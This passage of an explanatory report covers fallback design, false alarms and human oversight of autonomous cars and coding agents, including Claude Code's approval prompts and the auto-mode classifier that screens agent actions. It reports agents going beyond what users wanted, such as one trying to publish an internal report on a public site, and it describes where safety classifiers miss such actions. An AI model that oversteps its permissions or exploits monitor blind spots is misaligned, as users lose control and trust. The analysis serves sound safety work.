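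Fail-operational systems often use three autopilots, or two pairs that check each other. Their operating rules set an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew normally abandons the approach, but if it fails below, the landing continues.

This is safe because little time is left. Suppose each autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, an invented rate, and the failures are independent. On a normal approach an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second, so it takes about eight seconds to reach the runway from 100 feet. Allowing 20 seconds to include the flare and part of the rollout, the chance that one of the two remaining autopilots fails is 2 × 20 / 3,600,000, or about one in 90,000. Over another hour of flight it would be one in 500.

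The same reasoning applies to an agent that loses its backup server with one minute of a task left rather than six hours. But the calculation fails if the two remaining autopilots share the fault that disabled the first.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024) analysed the collision from the firms' reports and notes that the technical report is redacted. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Much of the public detail therefore comes from firms that Cruise paid, though their account is unflattering to the company.

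Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarise Exponent's findings, which give this sequence:

1. A human driver in the next lane, one car length ahead, hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The driver did not stop. Up to this point the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car.
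2. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her. Its left wheel ran over her, and it stopped.
3. She had dropped out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects. A wide-angle camera on the left still showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her.
4. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over to the kerb instead of staying where it was. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.
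5. The car drove forward with the woman underneath it before it stopped for good.

Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance and concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision. The reports were much more critical of what followed. They found that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation", as quoted by IoT World Today.

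Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another collision, but a car should stop and stay put when someone may be under it. Cruise's software could do either, but it misjudged the impact and pulled over when it should have stayed put.

Staying put after a minor scrape blocks a lane for a while, but moving after hitting a pedestrian can kill her, so the car should stay put if its software can't distinguish the two. The software also had a clue that didn't depend on classifying the impact, because it had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead who then disappeared. A simple rule could have kept the car stationary until the software or a person had accounted for her.

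Remote staff might have provided that check, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. The EU's rules might not have prevented the second movement either, even if they had applied in California. They require a vehicle to stop after an accident and then reach a minimal risk condition, and the software would presumably have treated pulling over as a way to reach that condition.

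Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying the car might pull over when it should have stayed still, for instance if the person it had hit was low on the ground ahead of it. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, alleging among other things that the company had not disclosed the car's second movement when it met with state officials the morning after the crash. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

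### What a stopped agent leaves behind

A language-model agent can usually stop without hitting anyone, but it may leave three kinds of unfinished work.

While a transaction is open, the database locks the rows the agent has changed, and some commands that alter a table's structure lock the whole table. An agent that asks a question in the middle of a transaction can block the shop's orders while it waits for an answer.

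A half-finished migration has made some of its changes permanent. The old and new versions of the data both exist, and some programs may use the old one while others use the new one.

Running jobs are processes that the agent started elsewhere, such as an import on a server or a task scheduled for the morning. They usually continue after the agent stops.

| When nobody answers, the agent | This works if | It goes wrong if |
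|---|---|---|
| Waits | Nothing is open and no deadline is near | It holds locks, its login expires, or the data changes in the meantime |
| Times out and takes a default action | The default does no harm | The default is a guess at what the owner wanted |
| Rolls back | All the changes are in one database | It has already sent e-mails or charged cards |
| Ends the session | Everything unfinished disappears with the connection | A job that it started elsewhere keeps running |

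### Losing the owner halfway through a migration

Suppose the online shop is moving 120,000 orders into a new table that records each order's currency. The agent copies them in 12 batches of 10,000. Each batch is a separate transaction, which also marks the original orders as copied. The agent has scheduled a job to switch the shop to the new table at 06:00.

At 01:00, six batches are finished and the seventh is open. The agent finds 310 old orders without a currency and asks the owner, who is asleep, whether they were in euros or pounds.

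If the agent waits, the 10,000 original orders in the seventh batch stay locked, and a customer who tries to cancel one of them gets a page that never loads. If it times out and assumes euros, some refunds may be wrong, and nobody will notice because a wrong currency looks the same as a right one.

Ending the session would leave the shop with half its orders missing when it opens, even though it seems the cautious choice. The database automatically undoes the seventh batch and releases the locks, but the 06:00 job still runs because the server's scheduler controls it.

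Rolling back everything would be safe once the agent had cancelled the switch, but it would discard six good batches for no benefit, since nothing reads the new table yet. The agent can do better:

1. It cancels the 06:00 switch and checks in the scheduler that the job has gone.
2. It rolls back the seventh batch, which releases the locks.
3. It copies the remaining orders but sets aside the 310 without a currency.
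4. It sends the owner an updated message and stops, with no transaction open.

By morning the new table holds 119,690 of the original orders and the shop is still using the old one. If the owner replies at 08:00 and the shop takes 40 orders an hour, the agent still has to copy the remaining 310 orders, about 280 new ones, and any that customers have changed since it copied them. If the missing currencies mean that the agent has misunderstood the old table altogether, it has wasted some computing time and the owner can delete the new table.

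This plan still depends on the agent to cancel the switch, and the agent may have crashed. In a safer design, the 06:00 job compares the two tables, checks that the owner has approved the switch, and does nothing unless both checks pass. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent crashes or the connection drops, the shop stays on the old table. The robot's spring-loaded brakes work on the same principle, clamping unless power holds them open.

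### Two signs of a bad fallback

A fallback works poorly if it depends on the part that has failed. When Cruise's car pulled over, it relied on the same software that had misjudged the impact and the car's lane. An agent whose database password has expired can't use that password to undo its changes, and a timer that runs inside the agent's process stops when the process does. PostgreSQL can end a session that has left a transaction idle for too long, and this works even if the agent has frozen, because the database runs the timer.

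A fallback is also poor if it leaves the person with a harder problem than the one the system couldn't solve. At 01:00 the shop's owner had to answer one question about currency. If the switch had run at 06:00, she would have woken to angry customers and two tables to merge, each missing some of the other's orders. Before the real migration, she could rehearse on the test copy by cutting the agent's connection at a few random points and timing how long a colleague takes to get the shop working again.

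## Keeping requests few enough to be read

A request may do no good, even when the person receiving it is awake and willing to help, if it is the fortieth that day and they have stopped reading them. Designers often cause this by having the system ask whenever something might be wrong, which looks cautious.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Of its 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%.

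In general, if b is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

The table shows how much each number matters.

| Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms per 100,000 actions | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
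| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 1,890 | 48% |

Catching every dangerous action barely improves the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold helps a lot but may be hard. It may be easier to run the detector only where danger is more common, as in the last row. If 90% of the agent's actions merely read files, a fixed rule can let them through. The remaining 10,000 actions still include all 100 dangerous ones, so nearly half of the alarms will be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the remaining actions are harder to tell apart and the detector would probably flag more than 1% of the safe ones.

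Reading 1,089 alarms at 30 seconds each would take the shop's owner about nine hours, or six minutes for each real danger. By the cost rule for asking, that is easily worth her time if each danger would cost her €1,000. But the calculation assumes that she reads the last alarm as carefully as the first.

### What false alarms do to attention

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

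Alarms that are usually false have a similar effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) sounded alarms while students worked on a demanding task, and varied the share that were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. A person who did the same with the detector above would respond to about one alarm in 12, without knowing which were real, and would stop about seven of the 100 dangerous actions. The students had nothing to lose, so this is a pessimistic guess for someone protecting their own data.

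False alarms don't always lead professionals to disregard alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging paths. Almost half were false, but the researchers found no sign that this made controllers ignore real alerts or react to them late. A controller can check an alert against the radar screen at a glance, and has often spotted the conflict already. False alarms probably do the most harm when checking them takes effort.

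Some people respond to needless alarms by switching them off. In August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing 156 people. The crew had not extended the flaps, and the alarm that should have warned them had no electrical power. The NTSB could not establish why the power was missing. But the alarm could sound needlessly during taxiing, and pilots told investigators that crews sometimes pulled its circuit breaker to silence it.

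Drivers often turn off warnings too. In a field test for NHTSA, Flannagan and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 2,000 General Motors cars and found that lane-departure warnings were off about half the time. Drivers left forward-collision warnings on far more often. A lane warning sounds whenever a driver crosses a line without signalling, even on purpose, so it is often correct but useless to the driver.

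Operators of chemical plants and refineries have the opposite problem, since they can't easily switch their alarms off. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, one every two to three seconds. The control system labelled 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the operators could hardly use the labels to decide which to deal with first.

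The process industries now set limits. The international standard body for automation, ISA, gives these targets for one operator in its alarm standard, ISA-18.2:

| Alarms per operator | How the standard rates it |
|---|---|
| About 1 in 10 minutes, or 150 a day | Very likely acceptable |
| About 2 in 10 minutes, or 300 a day | The most an operator can manage |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood, which should occupy less than 1% of the time |

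The standard also suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority. EEMUA, a British association of plant operators, says in its guide that operators will very likely abandon the alarm system if they get more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset.

These limits apply to trained people whose job is to watch the plant. A coding agent that acts every five seconds and asks about one action in ten sends its user 72 prompts an hour. That is six times the most that ISA considers manageable, and the user is probably trying to do something else.

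### The San Francisco power cut

Requests can also pile up when many machines rely on a few people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits at the intersection until they answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo has not published how many of those crossings involved a request.

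The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. But as the power cut continued into the evening, more of them reached dark intersections and requested confirmation, Waymo's product director told a city hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By about 5 pm, requests were arriving much faster than usual and staff were taking longer to answer. Cars waiting at dark intersections added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

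Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The company points out that the count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The surge of requests from cars also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. A company needs to reserve some staff for calls from people, so that an emergency service blocked by a car doesn't have to wait while staff handle cars'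 requests about traffic lights.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) at first suspected a different cause, that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed that possibility and two others. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo later confirmed that there were too many requests, but didn't explain in what order staff answered them.

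The order in which staff answer requests matters because some robotaxis were blocking others, as Smith noticed in pictures from that evening. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front does. Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, may be better described as Level 3 than Level 4.

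Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, though the software did determine how often the cars requested help. Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but the trouble came when the power cut made hundreds of cars send the same request within the same hour.

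### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December outage it made two main changes, which it described in its January filing.

On 20 December, the service was suspended nearly an hour after requests began to exceed normal levels. An internal alert now triggers when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that managers can act sooner.

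Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out. This removes the cause of the surge by giving the cars there the information that staff would otherwise have given each one separately, so they send fewer requests. An agent can use the same idea. When the shop's database agent found 310 orders without a currency, it sent one question about all of them. Asking about each order would have given the owner 310 prompts, most likely all with the same answer.

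Neither change helps if the next surge has another cause. An earthquake could produce hundreds of different questions about blocked roads, and no single answer would cover them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative could not tell the city's supervisors how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. He also couldn't commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, a step that would keep cars away from emergencies.

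### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published its request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. If cars send 30 requests a minute and staff can answer 20, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 150 after 15 minutes. If staff answer requests in order, the 150th in the queue waits 150 / 20 = 7.5 minutes.

If requests fall to 10 a minute after the surge, the staff reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it. A 15-minute surge therefore causes half an hour of delays.

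Waits also grow when staff can keep up on average, because requests arrive unevenly. For requests that arrive at random and vary in how long they take, the simplest model in queueing theory treats the staff as one server and gives an average wait of

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of requests per minute and μ is the number that the staff can answer per minute. With μ = 20, the average waits are:

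| Requests per minute | Share of capacity in use | Average wait before someone starts on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 9 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 57 seconds |
| 19.8 | 99% | about 5 minutes |

In a simplified model, if a team is busy 95% of the time, a 4% rise in requests makes the average wait five times as long. A real team of many people behaves a little differently, but its waits also rise steeply near full capacity.

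A company can reduce the harm from a queue by deciding which requests should wait. In the hypothetical surge, a car blocking a fire engine would wait 7.5 minutes if its request came last. If that request moved to the front, someone would start handling it within seconds, and the other 149 cars would wait slightly longer.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who runs several coding agents. If each question takes two minutes to read and answer properly, the developer can handle 30 an hour. Ten agents that each ask four questions an hour send 40. After three hours, 30 questions are waiting and the newest will wait an hour, unless the developer clears the queue the quickest way, by approving them without reading them.

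### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles have disclosed little about their remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven of them. All seven refused to tell him how often staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report argues for stricter rules, and the refusals support its case, because outsiders can't judge whether a team is large enough without knowing how many requests it receives.

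Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that makes over 400,000 trips a week. That is about 43 cars for each person, though not every car is on the road at once. Each request goes to whoever is free and has the right training, rather than to someone watching that car, and the exchange usually takes seconds.

Waymo told the senator in its letter that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before anyone replies, so 70 people can support many more cars. A request that the car can withdraw does little harm by waiting in a long queue, but a car at a dark traffic light waited for its answer. Staffing therefore depends more on the number of requests that stop the car than on the total.

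Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At 43 cars per person, it would need about 465 people on duty. With the present 70, each person would serve about 286 cars, and each car would have to request help about 85% less often to keep each person's workload the same. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and expects to adjust its staffing accordingly. But a lower average doesn't protect it against a night when all the cars request help at once.

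Zoox, a robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Fewer cars make fewer requests, which limits the queue, but they also provide fewer rides. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. This works however long the queue is, provided that there is somewhere to pull over.

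Staff can also give quick but wrong answers. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had told the senator that their cars would reject unsafe advice.

### Why Claude Code's users stopped reading

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

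A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of prompts if one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Better evidence comes from what users did to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether, much as the pilots had pulled the circuit breaker.

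Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole task, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Plans come up rarely and describe something the user has an opinion about, while a prompt may show only a line of shell code. The difference in rates doesn't measure only attention, though, because plans are probably wrong more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

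### Three tiers and a two-stage classifier

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which software decides about most actions without asking the user. It sorts them into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control, which keeps a history of every file.
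3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

The first two tiers raise the share of dangerous actions among those the classifier has to judge, as exempting harmless actions did in the opening example.

The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence at more length and can let the action through. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

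| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage would stop about 850, and the second would release all but 40 of them. But because the second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, it also lets more of the dangerous ones through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

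Even at these rates, a system that sent every block to the user would produce mostly false alarms if danger were as rare as in the opening example. With one dangerous action in 1,000, a detector that catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones is right in about 17% of its blocks.

Auto mode normally sends a blocked action back to the agent instead, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present because a program started the agent, auto mode ends the session. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore usually try again without interrupting the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

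The code editor Cursor has a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The company did not publish how many dangerous actions the classifier misses, so we can't tell from the lower number of interruptions whether users are safer.

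When Anthropic's classifier missed a danger, it had usually identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also ignores the agent's explanations and doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

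### The planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether people read approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. The researchers recorded whether the tester approved it, but approval had no effect. They also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

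The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each stopped a command that the other allowed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

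Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. So adding an inattentive person to a good automatic check gains very little.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline may come from tiredness and some from learning that the prompts were always harmless. But even the early rate was poor, so shorter sessions alone would not fix the problem.

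Anthropic, which ran the study, sells Claude Code and wants users to let the agent work for longer without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. People may read requests more carefully when their own company's data is at risk, or less carefully when they are under pressure to finish. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about cases where the danger depends on what the user meant.

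Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, comparable to deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

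Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with artificial dangerous actions and helped Anthropic strengthen it. The share that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test in April 2026, used tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the user's permission went, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded it. The test is harsher than everyday use and came before the August improvements. Nobody gave the same tasks to human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would have done better, but a user's answer is most useful in these cases because only the user knows what they meant.

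In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The August study suggests that few people do. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In mid-August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced that most of its other apps would follow.

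### A week of requests at the shop

Suppose the online shop's database agent takes 2,000 actions in a week, two of them dangerous. If the owner had to approve every action, she would see 2,000 prompts.

Letting the agent read data without asking removes 1,600 of them. A classifier that catches 90% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones would then stop about six of the remaining 400 actions, nearly a third of them dangerous. If the agent finds a safer way in half of those cases, about three questions a week reach the owner. She would also approve a plan before each large job, when her knowledge of the shop is most useful.

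About once every five weeks, the classifier would miss a dangerous action and she would get no prompt. In those cases she has to rely on the tested backup and the database's own limits. If some actions are too serious to leave to a classifier, such as deleting customer records, a fixed rule can always send them to her, but this will work only if there are few such actions.

She can also test whether she still reads the requests. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to test screeners. The shop's software could similarly send her one planted request a month that she should refuse, with an approve button that does nothing. After a year she would have 12 results, which is too few to tell whether she catches 90% or 70% of bad requests but enough to show whether she does better than Anthropic's testers.

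## Recording handovers and reading the records

A planted request tests whether the shop's owner still reads what the agent sends her. It can't test whether the agent asks at the right moments, so she also needs a record of real handovers. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to keep such records. Journalists and campaigners then used them to rank the companies, although the records couldn't support a ranking.

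### What California counted

The companies reported disengagements. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode in one of three cases:

- a failure of the autonomous technology came to light;
- safety required the test driver to switch the system off and take control at once;
- in a car without a driver, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required a deactivation.

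California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. The California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), had one row for each event. The company entered the date, the vehicle, the type of road, a description of the cause, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement. Separately, it reported how many miles each vehicle had driven itself each month.

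The definition left out many disengagements. In its report for 2016, Waymo wrote that its test cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, and that the vast majority of these disengagements were routine and unrelated to safety. It quoted the California DMV's explanation that the definition should keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". But when the DMV ended the reports in 2026, its *Final Statement of Reasons* described the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The agency that wrote the rule described it in two conflicting ways, so companies could probably have interpreted it either way.

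### The last reports

The final reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The California State Assembly puts the driverless share at 4.192 million miles, nearly half. A year earlier, only 552,895 of 4,498,066 test miles were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Driverless test mileage therefore grew more than sevenfold.

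The next table uses company figures that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took from the DMV's data and published in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The last column gives the range of rates compatible with each count (a 95% confidence interval), assuming disengagements happened at random.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Range allowing for chance |
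|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 740 |

The three companies' miles add up to about 4.7 million, close to the total minus the driverless miles, so the figures probably cover only driving with a safety driver on board.

Consumer Watchdog used the numbers to argue that Nuro's cars were not ready for a planned robotaxi service with Uber. At the time, the group was also opposing an Uber ballot measure to limit the company's legal liability. It noted that Nuro had driven 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. Chance can't explain the drop from 2,044 to 646, or the gaps between the companies, because the ranges in the table don't overlap. But the DMV states, with good reason, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

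### Why the figures can't rank companies

Each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. A company that reported every doubtful case would look worse than one that reported only clear failures. Apple's average rose from about one mile per disengagement to about 118 in one year, while it cut its testing sharply, according to Claims Journal (2020). Apple's software may have improved that much, but easier routes or a narrower way of counting could also explain the rise.

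Companies also tested on different roads. In the invented example below, company A's cars do better than company B's both in the city and on the motorway. Company B's overall figure is still three times as good, because it tests mostly on motorways.

| | City driving | Motorway driving | Overall miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 miles, 60 disengagements (one per 1,500 miles) | 10,000 miles, 1 disengagement | 1,639 |
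| Company B | 10,000 miles, 10 disengagements (one per 1,000 miles) | 90,000 miles, 10 disengagements (one per 9,000 miles) | 5,000 |

Readers could not correct for this from the reports, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type.

The reports also covered only testing on California's public roads. They left out simulation, tests in other states and, most importantly, driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. The statistics therefore left out most of Waymo's driving with paying passengers.

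Cautious test drivers also raised the disengagement count. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and another tells them to wait and see what the car does. The first company tests more safely and reports more disengagements. A driver who isn't watching, like Uber's operator in Tempe before the crash, is the least likely to cause a disengagement.

### What a clean record can prove

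Even a company with no disengagements at all can claim less than it may seem. If the true rate is p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without an event is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To find the highest event rate p compatible with a clean record over n miles at 95% confidence, we set the probability of no events, e^(−pn), to 0.05. Then pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. A company with no events in 30,000 miles can claim only that its rate is below about 1 in 10,000 miles. If the true rate were higher, a clean record that long would occur less than 5% of the time.

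The same calculation shows why test miles are weak evidence about fatal crashes. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Consumer Watchdog quotes, puts the distance needed at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions.

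The formula assumes that the company would have recorded any event that happened. It also assumes that the rate stays the same over the whole distance, although companies often update their software.

### The rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and ended the disengagement reports. The DMV said it did so because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had also lobbied against expanding them, arguing that other measures were more closely linked to safety.

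Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test vehicles must file monthly reports on four things, starting 120 days after the rules take effect:

- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active travel lane of a public road, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** While driving itself on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), a car slows by 3 metres per second or more, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
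- **System failures.** A malfunction prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, and a test driver takes over in response.
- **Miles.** The company reports how far each vehicle drove itself, with separate totals for testing with and without a driver.

The braking threshold matches the one for emergency manoeuvres in Regulation 157. The table compares the new reports with the weaknesses of the old ones.

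| Weakness of the old reports | What the new rules change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decided what counted | Hard braking has a numerical definition | The company still judges whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction |
| Companies drove on different roads | Each event comes with coordinates accurate to about 11 metres | Companies still don't report miles by type of road |
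| Only testing counted | Immobilisations, system failures and miles also cover deployed cars | Hard braking counts only during testing |
| A cautious driver raised the count | Precautionary takeovers no longer count | A takeover that prevented a crash may not count either |

The last row is the most worrying. Suppose a car's sensors and computers all work, but its software misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver brakes in time. ISO 21448 covers this kind of error, and a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. But the definition also includes situations that degrade the system's performance, and the list of causes includes the actions of other road users, so the DMV may well expect a report. The text leaves this unclear, but it does require a company to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

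The old form also showed who had started each disengagement, so readers could work out how often the car had detected its own failure and how often the driver had to. The new monthly report on system failures includes the time, place and cause, but not who noticed the failure first, so it is less useful for judging how well cars diagnose themselves.

The definition of immobilisation is clear but narrow. During the San Francisco power cut, people had to retrieve the car in fewer than 4% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops, so under this definition the night might have produced only about 60 reports, even though streets across the city were blocked. When a stop does count, the report gives its length, what the company tried before someone moved the car, whether the car blocked emergency services, and whether any of the company's other cars were stuck within 50 metres.

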